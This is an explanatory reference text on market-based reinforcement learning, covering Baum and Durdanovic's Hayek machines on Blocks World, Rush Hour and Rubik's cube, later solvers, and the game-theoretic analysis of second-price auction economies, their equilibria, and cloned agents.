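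Money leaving the economy was harmful too. When the tax was too high, the population collapsed to essentially random agents. The equation for total wealth shows how this can happen. If 1,000 agents each execute 1,000 instructions before each of ten auctions, they execute 10 million instructions in total. They pay 10 in tax at the usual rate of one millionth per instruction, or 100 at ten times that rate. The reward for solving a template with 50 blocks is 50, so at the higher rate the economy shrinks even when it solves the problem. Good agents then fall below their initial capital along with bad ones, so survival no longer depends on merit.

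Baum and Durdanovic describe these runs in a few sentences, without learning curves or counts, so it is unclear how quickly and reliably the collapse occurred. The bugs are still useful evidence because nobody planned them as tests. They also make it less likely that the effect depends on one way of creating money.

Baum and Durdanovic broke property rights by changing how Hayek3 chose the winner. They had it pick a winner at random, with probability proportional to its bid, as in Wilson's zeroth-level classifier system, a simplified version of Holland's design. With only this change, Hayek3 never solved Blocks World problems with more than six blocks and made no progress on Rubik's cube. It failed even when the agents had NumCorrect, a built-in function that counts the blocks already in the right place. With NumCorrect and the usual auction, Hayek3 solved 100-block problems virtually every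 time.

A small example shows how this rule undermines prices. Suppose one agent bids 10, another bids 9 and 98 agents bid 1 each. The bids add up to 117, so the highest bidder wins only about 9 per cent of the time. The average winning price is

$$\frac{10^2 + 9^2 + 98 \times 1^2}{117} \approx 2.38.$$

An agent that bids 1, wins and does nothing can expect to resell the world for 2.38, a profit of 1.38. An agent that pays 10 for a state worth 10 to a competent successor can't expect to recover its money, because a competent successor will probably not win. The owner can't protect itself by outbidding the others either, because a higher bid only improves its chances of keeping the world.

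The failed runs fit this explanation, but they don't rule out another. Random selection also gives control to worse agents more often, which would hurt performance even if every agent received the credit it deserved. If the right agent won 95 per cent of the time, the chance of a hundred correct choices in a row would be about 0.6 per cent. Some mistakes in Blocks World can be undone, so the effect would be smaller than this, but it would grow with the number of auctions. A more direct test of property rights would have let the highest bidder win but split each reward among several agents.

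Baum and Durdanovic also cite classifier systems, which rarely sustain chains of more than a few agents, whereas Hayek3's chains run to hundreds. This fits their account, but the two designs differ in many other ways, including the language of their programs and how agents compute their bids. The created-money runs are probably the strongest evidence, because the agents in them kept learning and only the source of their profit changed.

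### Selling the world in pieces

Having a single owner removes disputes over reward, but it also means that an agent has to buy the whole world to change any part of it. In the maze that Kwee and colleagues used, for example, two positions looked identical but required different moves, so the learner had one bit of memory to tell them apart. One agent, whose only job was to set that bit, bought the whole world for 100, set the bit and resold the world for 100.

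Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that real markets work differently, because people trade particular goods and nobody has to price the state of the world. They call a design like the Hayek machine a *deep market*, in which a single good passes through a sequence of agents. They propose a *wide market*, in which the state is divided into goods and each agent owns a bundle of them. An agent's actions change only its own bundle, so many agents can act at once. An agent that turns ore and coal into iron needs to know only the prices of those three goods.

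A single auction can't allocate such goods, because what an agent will pay for one may depend on whether it gets another. Ore is of little use to the iron maker without coal. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead require a set of prices and an allocation that together meet three conditions:

- Agents receive the full quantity of every good.
- No agent pays more for its bundle than it values it.
- Each agent gets the bundle that it likes best at those prices.

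Payments still cancel. Each agent receives the market price of the goods it held before trading and pays the market price of the goods it holds afterwards. Trading changes who owns the goods but not how much there is of each, so the agents' total receipts equal their total payments, and money again enters only as reward.

Property rights are harder to carry over to Blocks World. In the wide market, each agent's reward depends only on what happens to its own goods. In Blocks World, the reward comes only for a complete copy of the template, so if each block had a different owner, no owner would earn anything. One agent would have to buy all the blocks it needed, and the owner of the last one could demand almost the whole reward for it. If the owners shared the reward instead, the dispute over ownership that ruined Holland's systems would return. Goods help most when the task separates into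 parts that have value on their own.

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh identify two other problems. First, computing prices that meet the three conditions is often intractable, and they assume a procedure that does it. Second, agents that see only part of the state can trade only that part, but their actions also affect the hidden part. How to assign the hidden part to the owners of the visible part is an open question. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh expect wide markets to perform much better than deep ones because the agents can be simpler, but they present no experiments. They also leave open how to express standard reinforcement learning tasks in this form.

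The way prices pass value backwards does carry over. If one more unit of ore lets the iron maker produce 0.5 units of iron, and iron sells for 10 a unit, the iron maker can pay up to 5 for that ore. A paint maker gets 0.2 units of pigment from the same ore and sells pigment for 20 a unit, so it can pay up to 4. If 60 per cent of the ore goes to the iron maker and 40 per cent to the paint maker, an average unit of ore is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6. The price of ore therefore comes from the prices of iron and pigment, which in turn come from prices another step closer to the consumer.

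For a single good, the rule is

$$p_i = u_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j\, p_j,$$

where *p_i* is the value of a unit at place *i*, *u_i* is any direct benefit it provides there, *w_ij* is the share that goes on to place *j*, and *c_j* is how much output one more unit of input produces at *j*. If the shares are the probabilities of moving from one state to another and every *c_j* equals the discount factor γ, this becomes the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. With several goods, a table of conversion rates takes the place of *c_j*, since one input can contribute to several outputs.

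Prices can satisfy this relation even when the goods go to the wrong places, because the prices are based on whatever shares are in use. In the example, the system would gain by sending more ore to the iron maker, where a unit is worth 5 instead of 4. It should continue until extra ore becomes less productive there and the two values are equal. The Hayek machine sells the world as a whole to the highest bidder, so it has no shares to adjust.

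## What did the Hayek machines learn to solve, and where did they stop?

The best Hayek machine copied random stacks of 200 coloured blocks almost nine times out of ten, while other learning programs managed stacks of about eight. It relied on NumCorrect, a built-in count of correctly placed blocks. On Rush Hour and Rubik's cube, the machines made partial progress and then stopped improving.

### Copying a stack in a small space

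Blocks World is hard because the learner can work only in stacks 1, 2 and 3. If the next block it needs is at the bottom of stack 3, it has to move everything above that block to stack 2 or onto the unfinished copy in stack 1, and may have to move it all again later. Baum compared this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of discs between three pegs. The learner also has to discover from reward alone that the goal is to copy the template. It can't memorise the answers, because three colours allow about 10⁹⁵ different templates of 200 blocks.

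Baum and Durdanovic adjusted the size of the training problems as Hayek3's performance changed. They drew problems evenly from sizes between 1 and 2 + *m* + *m*/5, where *m* was a working size, so with *m* at 10 the largest problems had 14 blocks. The program raised *m* by one when Hayek3 solved more than 75 per cent of problems of size *m* and more than 30 per cent of the next size up. It lowered *m* when success dropped below 25 per cent at size *m* and below 70 per cent at the next size down.

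With NumCorrect, Hayek3 reached its near-perfect record on 100-block problems after a few hundred thousand training problems. Its best run solved almost 90 per cent of 200-block problems in three colours. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz Pentium II, and the trained system then solved a new 200-block problem in a few seconds. Extra colours made the task harder because the next block needed was more likely to be deep in a stack. With 10 or 20 colours, populations grew to as many as 3,000 agents and learned to consistently solve problems of up to 50 blocks.

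Hayek3 began to solve problems effectively when a gap opened between the first and last winning bids in a problem. Until then, winning bids had been about the same whether the copy was nearly finished or not yet begun.

### Cleaners, stackers and closers

The successful populations all settled on the same division of labour. Each agent's bid was roughly *A* × NumCorrect + *B*, where NumCorrect is the number of correct blocks at the bottom of stack 1 after the agent's simulated moves. *A* and *B* were complicated expressions that came out nearly constant. Baum and Durdanovic named three types of agent:

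- A few *cleaners*, with a positive *B*, take several blocks off stack 1.
- About 1,000 *stackers*, with a small or negative *B*, shuffle blocks between stacks 2 and 3 and put several on stack 1.
- *Closers*, with a *B* slightly above the stackers', declare the copy finished.

An example with invented values shows how the bids put these agents in the right order. Let *A* be 1 for every agent, and let *B* be 0.5 for cleaners, 0 for stackers and 0.1 for closers. The template has ten blocks.

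| State of stack 1 | Best cleaner's bid | Best stacker's bid | Closer's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct block under several wrong ones | 1.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| One correct block with nothing on top | 0.5 | 4 | 1.1 |
| All ten blocks correct | 7.5 | 9 | 10.1 |

In the first row, no stacker can raise the count, because anything it adds lands on a wrong block. The cleaner wins because its *B* is higher. Once the wrong blocks are gone, a stacker that can add three correct blocks easily outbids the rest. When the copy is complete, the closer wins because any other agent's action would spoil it.

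The strategy fails when the next block lies under five or ten others and none of the stackers has a sequence that reaches it. With these numbers, the closer would then win the auction too early and end the problem without a reward.

### Learning to count

NumCorrect gave the machine a considerable head start. In *Yes we think, but not like a machine does*, a review of Baum's book *What Is Thought?*, the computer scientist Tony Hoare (2004) noted that this count was crucial both for choosing a move and for setting a sensible bid.

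Baum and Durdanovic also ran Hayek3 without a built-in count of matching levels, so the agents had to build one from an instruction that looks up the colour at a given position. The exact formula counts levels upward for as long as the colours of the template and the copy match and the template has not run out. Hayek3 found the first condition but not the second. The omission matters only when the copy is complete, because both stacks are then empty at the next level and still count as matching. With this approximate formula, Hayek3 solved problems of about 50 blocks.

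To turn the approximate formula into the exact one, a mutation had to insert a whole working condition at once. Baum and Durdanovic made this easier by adding an instruction, R(*a*, *b*), which runs *a* half the time and *b* half the time. If *a* would earn an agent 2 per problem and *b* would earn it 4, an agent with R(*a*, *b*) earns 3 on average. A later mutation can then replace R(*a*, *b*) with *b*.

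With R in the language, Hayek3 consistently discovered the exact formula, but after a week it could reliably solve only 20-block problems. Baum and Durdanovic blamed computing time. A loop that executed hundreds of slow instructions had replaced a single built-in one, and the runs were perhaps 100 times slower. Because the learning curve had a similar shape, they expected a faster computer to make up the difference. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the approximate formula also needs a loop and runs with that formula reached 50 blocks.

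### The competition in 2000

Baum and Durdanovic also tested several other methods on Blocks World. A neural network trained by temporal differences to estimate the value of positions learned to solve four-block problems, or eight-block ones with NumCorrect as an input. Beyond eight blocks, its learning became unstable and its performance crashed. Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs and has no internal market, solved 80 per cent of four-block problems and 30 per cent of five-block problems. Both methods had an easier task than Hayek3 because the experimenters told them when the copy was complete.

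The network was at a disadvantage because its fixed number of inputs covered only the top five blocks of each stack, whereas Hayek3's programs could access any block. Genetic programming is a fairer comparison because it used the same expression language as Hayek3.

Another of their tests helps explain Hayek3's advantage. They evolved expressions in Hayek3's language to judge positions, but had the program choose one grab and drop at a time. It solved only single-digit problems. To detect progress after a single move, an evaluator has to account for details such as how many blocks cover the next one needed. An agent that makes tens of moves before the next auction can often place a block, so a simple count is enough to show progress. The market therefore helped partly by letting useful sequences of moves evolve together with estimates of their results.

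### Four languages for the agents

| Version | Language of the agents | Result on Blocks World |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek1 | Simple rules | Any size, but only with extra reward for partial progress |
| Hayek2 | Machine language | Small problems |
| Hayek3 | Typed expressions | Up to 200 blocks with NumCorrect, 20 to 50 without |
| Hayek4 | Pattern-matching rules | Any size |

Hayek1's dependence on extra reward came from its language, in which many of the programs a person could write would bankrupt their agents.

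Hayek2 seems to have solved only small Blocks World problems. In 1998 Baum and Durdanovic wrote that it evolved code that solved such problems and did better than their hill-climbing and genetic programs. Two years later they called its language ineffective and reported that their previous economic models had solved problems with four or five blocks. Problems that small would be consistent with both assessments.

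Hayek4, described in Baum and Durdanovic's *An Artificial Economy of Post Production Systems* (2000), used a language that can in principle express any computation. Baum and Durdanovic believed that Hayek3's language could not, which would explain why Hayek3 only produced solvers for stacks of limited height. A Hayek4 agent matches a pattern against a string that describes the world. In the string "babc:cbb::a", the template is "babc" from the bottom up. Stack 1 holds "cbb", stack 2 is empty and stack 3 holds "a".

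Baum and Durdanovic reported a set of five such rules that solves problems of any height. Kwee and colleagues show the rules working on this string. An agent whose pattern matches every position bid 7.78 and emptied stack 1 onto stack 3. Agents with more specific patterns then won with bids of 8.07. When stack 1 matched the template so far and the next block needed was in stack 3, one of these agents moved the top block of stack 3 to stack 2. Another moved a block from stack 2 to stack 1 when it was the next one needed. The copy was complete after eleven moves. The patterns compare whole stretches of a stack at once, so the agents need no counting function.

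When Kwee and colleagues installed the five rules by hand, their version of Hayek4 built stacks of 20 within 800 problems and 30 within 1,000. When the machine had to find the rules itself, it typically stopped at a height of five, so the one independent attempt described here didn't reproduce the strongest Blocks World result. Unlike the original, their version allowed each agent only one rule, paid a fixed reward of 100 whatever the size of the problem, and adjusted bids by temporal differences as well as by selection. Any of these changes might have caused the failure.

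### One bit of memory

In Blocks World the agents can see everything that matters. Kwee and colleagues tested whether a Hayek machine could cope with seeing less by building a maze with two positions that look the same. The learner starts at the far left or far right, and the food is in the middle. The learner senses only whether each of the four neighbouring cells is open. It must go east from the look-alike cell on the left and west from the one on the right.

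The one-bit memory is a register that agents read as part of the current state and some agents can write to. After about 1,000 runs, the population had learned to have 0 in the register when approaching from the left and 1 when approaching from the right. An east-moving agent then bid only when the register held 0, and a west-moving agent only when it held 1. The population grew to 1,000 or more agents early on, then shrank to eight.

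The solution was slightly wasteful. The agent that took the first step north acted only when the register held 1, although north was correct on both sides. When the system was on the left with the register at 0, it therefore set the register to 1, moved north and set it back to 0 before turning east. An agent that ignored the register would have avoided both writes.

The agents that wrote to memory earned all their income by reselling the right to act. The experiment shows that such agents can evolve, but it used only one bit of memory in a tiny maze, so it provides little evidence about tasks with many things to remember.

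### Agents that create agents

Hayek3 normally makes new agents by random mutation. Baum and Durdanovic also tried a version in which some agents specialised in writing others. These *creation agents* didn't bid. They held instructions for building a new program or altering an existing one, for example by changing the "and" between two conditions to "or".

Creation agents earned the usual creator's share of profits, but when one altered existing code, half of that share went to whoever held the rights in the code. This was a simple form of intellectual property. Creation agents could also produce other creation agents, so the population could in principle learn to improve itself.

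Baum and Durdanovic tested the creation agents against a control in which these agents worked as usual, but the program replaced each agent they made with a mutated one. After a week, the system with real creation agents performed 30 to 50 per cent better than the control. Some creation agents had learned to modify sequences of grabs and drops in ways that produced good stackers or cleaners. But matching patterns against other agents' code took so much computing time that the system did no better than ordinary Hayek3. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

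### Rush Hour and Rubik's cube

The Rush Hour puzzles come in a commercial set of 40. Baum and Durdanovic ranked them by how many moves a random search needed, from 1,394 for the easiest to 209,923 for the hardest. They trained the machine on these puzzles with some cars removed, and put cars back as it improved. Solving a full puzzle paid an amount equal to its rank, and versions with fewer cars paid much less, down to about a hundredth.

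A typical run solved about five full puzzles at a time, and the best run solved nine. Over all runs, the machine solved 15 of the 40, none of them among the ten hardest. Two to five agents usually shared the work on a puzzle. The machine had trained on these same puzzles, so the result doesn't show that it could solve new ones, as it could in Blocks World. Genetic programming with the same instructions never solved a full puzzle, even when Baum and Durdanovic trained it on the first one alone.

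For Rubik's cube, Baum and Durdanovic tried several languages, rewards and training schedules, all with creation agents. In one series, they started with cubes one turn from solved, increased the scrambling as the machine learned, and paid only for a complete solution. Given a count of correctly coloured squares, the machine solved 80 per cent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40 per cent of those scrambled with 30. Random turns partly undo one another, so these cubes can often be solved in fewer turns than were used to scramble them.

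In another series, Baum and Durdanovic presented fully scrambled cubes and rewarded partial progress. The machine learned to place about ten of the puzzle's small cubes, which completes one layer and two pieces of the next. They say it could unscramble about half of a cube, further than many people get, but Hoare called the Rubik's cube results unimpressive.

### Code too long to find

Every version of the Rubik's cube experiment improved for a few days and then levelled off. As a cube gets closer to being solved, it becomes harder to make progress without undoing earlier work. Doing so takes a long sequence of moves, and completing only part of the sequence usually doesn't help. Baum and Durdanovic concluded that Hayek could solve a problem only if the longest single piece of code it needed was short enough to find.

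A market doesn't remove this limit, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose there are 20 possible instructions at each point in a program. A random guess gets a three-instruction piece right once in 8,000 tries and a six-instruction piece right once in 64 million. Dividing the problem among agents and paying each for its part helps if each half of the longer piece is profitable by itself, because the machine can then find one half and then the other in about 16,000 tries. If only the complete piece earns anything, finding the first half brings no reward, and the machine still needs about 64 million tries.

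Blocks World suits this kind of learning because a stacker that places one more block already makes money. The missing condition in the counting formula was a small case of the opposite problem, which R solved by making the jump less abrupt. Baum and Durdanovic had hoped that creation agents would learn to make longer jumps, but these agents didn't extend what the machine could do. A more powerful language didn't help with the cube either, and Hayek4 also got stuck on it. One of the languages used for the cube also limited what agents could express, because they could refer to coloured squares but not to a small cube with several faces.

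### The same puzzles since 2000

Later programs solved Rubik's cube without having to evolve long pieces of code. *Towards Learning Rubik's Cube with N-tuple-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits the breakthrough to deep-learning systems of 2018 and 2019, which learned to solve cubes however scrambled they were. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018) reports a median solving time of 10 minutes on test cubes scrambled with 1,000 random turns.

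*A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on randomly scrambled cubes to predict how many turns each had undergone. Its solver explores many sequences of turns at once, keeping up to about 17 million of the most promising positions at each step. When the solver ran with 26 networks and kept the shortest answer for each cube, it found a shortest possible solution for 98.4 per cent of 1,000 test cubes. It was also the first learned solver for the larger 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 cubes. The solver in *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) takes an average of 1.74 seconds to solve an ordinary cube on one graphics processor.

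These solvers can work with inaccurate estimates because they search so widely. A Hayek machine commits to one of a few hundred sequences after every auction, so one of its agents must already have a sequence that makes progress.

Progress on Blocks World is harder to compare, because recent tests let the learner spread blocks over an unlimited table. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a neural network on problems with four to seven blocks. The network solved every test problem, with up to 17 blocks in a single tower or 20 in several, and almost always found the shortest possible plan.

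Large language models now handle far bigger problems without special training. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 of 45 tasks with 5 to 477 blocks, while the best conventional planning program solved 29. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) found that the same model could produce shortest plans for towers of more than 100 blocks, although it failed on about 42 per cent of a series of problems with up to 220 blocks. When the blocks it needed got in each other's way, it solved the problem about as often but found the shortest plan half as often.

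According to Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini models often put every block on the table and then build the goal from scratch. That strategy wouldn't work in Baum's version of the problem, where blocks can only be moved among three stacks.

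## When is it best for an agent to bid what its action is worth?

The Hayek machine improves its bids by bankrupting agents that bid badly, which can take a long time and isn't guaranteed to work. Chang and colleagues instead let each agent adjust its own bids to raise its profit, and they look for a payment rule under which an agent profits most by bidding what its action is worth. They choose the second-price auction and prove that accurate bidding is then a stable outcome. There are other stable outcomes, however, and in some of them the wrong agent wins.

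A task with two steps and two agents, A and B, is enough to follow the argument. At each step the winner of the auction acts:

| State | If A acts | If B acts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Earns 3, leads to X | Earns 0, leads to Y |
| X | Earns 2, episode ends | Earns 4, episode ends |
| Y | Earns 10, episode ends | Earns 6, episode ends |

In X and Y, each action is worth its reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, A's action at the start has a Q-value of 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6, and B's has 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The best plan is for B to act first and A second, even though A's action would earn more immediately.

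### If the agents already knew their Q-values

Suppose first that each agent knows the Q-value of its action, and that winning the auction is worth exactly that much. The winner's profit is then its Q-value minus the highest rival bid. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy because, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains, an agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. At the start, B bids 9 and A bids 6.6, so B wins with a profit of 2.4. Chang and colleagues prove that in this setting the agents' dominant strategies always produce the system's optimal policy.

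The result is of little use on its own, because a reinforcement learner is still trying to find the Q-values. An engineer who already had them could choose the action with the largest Q-value in each state without holding an auction.

### Letting the next auction set the value

Chang and colleagues therefore replace the Q-value with something an agent can observe, namely what it earns and what it gets for the state it produces. If agent *i* wins in state *s_t*, its profit is

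$$U^i_{s_t} = \underbrace{r(s_t, i) + \gamma \max_k b^k_{s_{t+1}}}_{\text{value of winning}} \;-\; \underbrace{\max_{j \neq i} b^j_{s_t}}_{\text{price}}.$$

The first term, *r(s_t, i)*, is the reward the agent receives from the world for its action. The second is the highest bid for the next state, discounted by one step. Agent *i*'s own bid is included because an agent may buy the next state from itself. The last term is the price, the highest bid in the current auction from any agent other than *i*.

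The seller receives the highest bid, but the next winner pays only the second-highest, so the two amounts can differ and the difference is money from nowhere. Chang and colleagues call a task with these payments a Market MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task.)

An agent that buys a state to resell it can't know what winning is worth without knowing the later bids. In the two-step task, if the agents in Y bid only 2 and 1, B can sell Y for 2, which is worth 1.8 after discounting. If B still bids 9 at the start, it wins, pays A's bid of 6.6 and loses 4.8. A can also bid too little. If B bid 20 in X, winning at the start would be worth 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21 to A. By bidding 6.6 against B's 9, A would miss a profit of 12. No bid at the start is best against every set of later bids, so neither agent has a dominant strategy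 there.

What remains is a Nash equilibrium. Assume that every other agent, at every step, bids the Q-value of its action. The highest bid for the next state is then the highest Q-value in that state, and the value of winning now is

$$r(s_t, i) + \gamma \max_k Q^*(s_{t+1}, k).$$

By the Bellman optimality equation, this is *i*'s own Q-value. Since the price doesn't depend on *i*'s bid, no other bid is better for *i* than that value. The same is true for every agent at every step, so no agent gains by being the only one to bid something other than its Q-value. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021) describes the design as a way to interpret the Bellman equation as a sale between agents.

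In a single auction with known values, an agent does best to bid what its action is worth whatever the others bid, but across steps the proof shows only that accurate bids are the best reply to accurate bids. Summaries of the theory often overstate this result. Chang and colleagues say in their plain-language account that the agents' dominant strategies coincide with the optimal policy, and *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* says that the auction makes agents bid their Q-values whatever the others bid. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* states the result more carefully, as a proof that *a* Nash equilibrium of the market gives an optimal policy.

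### Working backwards from the last step

When the task has a fixed last step, Chang and colleagues can say more. Their proof starts at the end and moves towards the beginning:

1. At the last step there is nothing left to sell, so winning is worth the immediate reward. That is an ordinary second-price auction with known values, and truthful bidding is dominant. Every other bid is *weakly dominated*, meaning that some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. The proof deletes those bids.
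2. One step earlier, only truthful bids remain for the following auction, so the resale price of every state is fixed. The value of winning is now the agent's Q-value, whatever anyone bids in the current auction. Truthful bidding has become dominant here too, and the proof deletes the other bids.
3. The same argument applies to the step before that, and so on back to the first.

In the two-step task, deletion leaves only the truthful bids at the last step, which are 10 and 6 in Y and 2 and 4 in X. The agents at the start can therefore count on selling X for 4 and Y for 10. This rules out the cases that made truthful bidding risky, a top bid of 2 in Y or 20 in X. A's value is 6.6 and B's is 9, and each does best to bid exactly its value.

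| State | Bids left | Winner | Price | Winner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A 6.6, B 9 | B | 6.6 | 9 − 6.6 = 2.4 |
| Y | A 10, B 6 | A | 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

The procedure is called *iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies*. It strengthens the result from "accurate bidding is an equilibrium" to "accurate bidding is the only equilibrium left", but it also requires more of the agents. In a Nash equilibrium, an agent only needs to respond well to the bids it faces. To reach the surviving bids by reasoning, it would have to assume that the agents at the next step avoid dominated bids, that those agents assume the same about the step after, and so on to the end. In a task with 100 steps, an agent bidding at the first step would need a chain of 99 such assumptions.

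The agents also need the remaining time as an input, because Q-values near a deadline differ from earlier ones. In Murphy's column of five cells, moving down from cell 2 is normally worth 0.9, but with one move left it is worth nothing because the episode ends in cell 3, before the learner reaches the reward.

### How much the deletion argument can bear

Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2011) warn in *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* that deleting weakly dominated strategies in a different order can remove different strategies. Chang and colleagues delete every agent's dominated bids in the same round, and their uniqueness claim depends on this.

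Suppose that in X the procedure first deletes all of A's bids except 2, before turning to B. Every bid above 2 now wins for B at a price of 2, so all of them are equally good for B, and the procedure keeps a bid of 20 as well as the truthful 4. B, the right agent, still wins in X. But if B bids 20, A can sell X for 20, so winning at the start is worth 21 to A, and it outbids B's 9. The system goes to X and gets a return of 6.6 instead of 9. These bids also form a Nash equilibrium, because B can't gain by lowering a bid that doesn't affect its price, and at the start it would have to pay 21 for something worth 9.

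In other auctions, the procedure can eliminate every strategy. *The Declining Price Anomaly is not Universal in Multi-Buyer Sequential Auctions* (2019) gives an example, a second-price auction with bidders whose values depend on one another. The Market MDP avoids this problem because the values at the last step are just rewards, which don't depend on anyone's bid.

If a task has no last step, bids can't be worked out backward from it. Imagine a state in which two agents have an action that changes nothing, while a third can end the episode for a reward of 3. There is no discounting and no time limit. If both idle agents bid 5, the winner pays 5 because it expects to sell the same state for 5 one step later. The third agent won't pay 5 to earn 3. No agent gains by changing its bid at any one step, so the system idles forever. A discount factor of 0.9 would prevent this particular outcome,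 since a buyer would pay 5 for a resale worth only 4.5. A deadline would also prevent it, because the idle action is worthless at the last step. For tasks without a deadline, though, Chang and colleagues prove only that accurate bidding is one equilibrium.

### Agents that look one sale ahead

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, point out that the result holds for myopic agents, which care only about the profit on the current purchase. The same agent may act at many steps of an episode, so one might expect it to care about its total profit across the episode.

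An agent that added up its profits over the two steps would quickly learn to overbid. If B buys the start for 6.6 as before, then bids 1,000 in Y instead of 6, it wins Y, pays A's bid of 10 and earns 6, a loss of 4. But B is also the seller of Y, so it receives the highest bid, its own 1,000, which is worth 900 after discounting. The agent would make this trade every time, and accurate bidding would no longer be an equilibrium.

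Closing that loophole wouldn't be enough, because bidders can also gain by looking ahead in ordinary sequential auctions. *Limits of Efficiency in Sequential Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Syrgkanis, 2013) describes two identical items sold one after the other, with each winner paying its own bid. A wholesaler values each item at 9, and a retailer wants just one, at 5. To win both, the wholesaler has to pay 5 each time, for a total gain of 8. It does better to let the retailer win the first item, even though the retailer values it less, because the retailer then drops out and the wholesaler gets the second item for nothing, gaining 9.

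The outcome survives iterated deletion. Feldman and colleagues note that deletion stops bidders from credibly threatening to overbid on the last item, but they construct other cases in which the waste still grows in proportion to the number of items and bidders. Chang and colleagues' optimal policy depends on both deletion and short-sighted bidders.

Learning agents are at least easy to make short-sighted, because the engineer decides what each agent's training rewards. Chang and colleagues train each bid on the profit from that one purchase. Each agent therefore faces a *contextual bandit* problem, in which it sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one payoff, with no later consequences to plan for. Nobody could impose the same restriction on separate firms that trade with one another.

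### Equilibria in which the wrong agent wins

Even with short-sighted agents and a single step, an auction can have equilibria besides truthful bidding, such as the one in which Cora's bid of 20 kept the item from Ben. Chang and colleagues give a more extreme example, with two agents for which winning is worth 1 and 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to take its place, so the worse action keeps winning.

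The outcome can be arbitrarily bad. If the second agent's action were worth 90, the bids of 100 and 0 would still be an equilibrium. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2012) observe in *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* that any bidder can win a second-price auction this way if it bids high enough and the others bid 0. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) treats the problem as well known.

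Paes Leme and colleagues call an equilibrium *envy-free* if no loser would rather be the winner at the price the winner pays. The equilibrium here fails that test because the second agent would rather win at the winner's price of 0, but the second-price rule would charge it 100. Under the first-price rule, the overbidder would have to pay its own bid of 100 for something worth 1, so it would soon stop overbidding.

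Auction theorists usually rule out such cases by assuming that no bidder bids more than the item is worth to it. Caragiannis and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that overbidding exposes a bidder to losses and brings no benefit. The assumption is harder to defend in an auction economy, where an agent's value depends on later bids and the agent has to discover it by trading. Paes Leme and colleagues add that when later auctions matter to a bidder, bidding above the value of the current item may not be a dominated strategy.

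Iterated deletion removes the bid of 100, since a bid of 1 never earns less and earns more whenever a rival bids between 1 and 100. But in this equilibrium, no rival makes such a bid, so the overbidding agent earns 1 per auction with either bid and has no reason to prefer the truthful bid of 1. The other agent has no reason to change its bid either, because it gets zero whether it bids 0, 2 or 50.

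### What clones change

Chang and colleagues propose creating the missing competition by giving every action at least two agents, which they call clones. At the accurate equilibrium, two clones have the same Q-value and make the same bid, so the winner pays exactly what it bid. They also expect clones to pressure a rogue winner, because it would risk losing to a rival with the same value. However, they prove only that accurate bidding is an equilibrium of the cloned system, not that the bad equilibria disappear.

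Whether they disappear depends on how the clones are tied together. The following check is this reference's own reasoning and does not come from the paper. Let there be two clones of the action worth 1 and two of the action worth 2:

| Bids of the clones worth 1 | Bids of the clones worth 2 | Price | Winner's profit | Can anyone gain by changing its bid alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
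| 100 and 100 | 0 and 0 | 100 | −99 | Yes, either overbidder by bidding 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes, a clone worth 2 by bidding 1.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 | No |

In the first row the clones bid independently, and the wrong-winner equilibrium survives. One clone bids 100 and its twin bids 0. The twin would have to pay 100 to win something worth 1, so it has no more reason to raise its bid than the other losers do. Adding more clones that bid 0 would not remove the equilibrium.

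If clones of the same action must bid the same amount, the wrong action can't win in equilibrium. The winner always pays its own bid, because its twin bid the same amount. If two clones of an action worth 1 bid more than 1, the winner loses money, and if they bid 1 or less, a clone of an action worth 2 can outbid them at a profit. The requirement also fixes the price at 2. If both clones of the action worth 2 bid 1.80, each could gain by bidding slightly more than its twin, and this remains true until they bid 2. In the two-step task, the requirement also rules out the bid of 20 in X, because if two clones of B bid 20, the winner would pay 20 for a reward of 4.

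The check assumes that each clone judges a change of bid by its own profit, with its twin's bid held fixed. A single learner setting both bids to maximise the pair's joint profit could lower the price by lowering both bids, so the pair worth 2 would drop its bids from 2 to just above 1. The auction would in effect become a first-price auction, which again rewards bidding low.

In most of their experiments, Chang and colleagues use an arrangement close to the one that works. Two clones share a bidding rule that gives a probability distribution over bids. Each clone draws its own bid from that distribution and records its own profit, so their bids are similar but rarely identical. Giving the clones separate rules made little difference to overall performance, so training independent clones does not necessarily lead to the bad equilibrium they allow.

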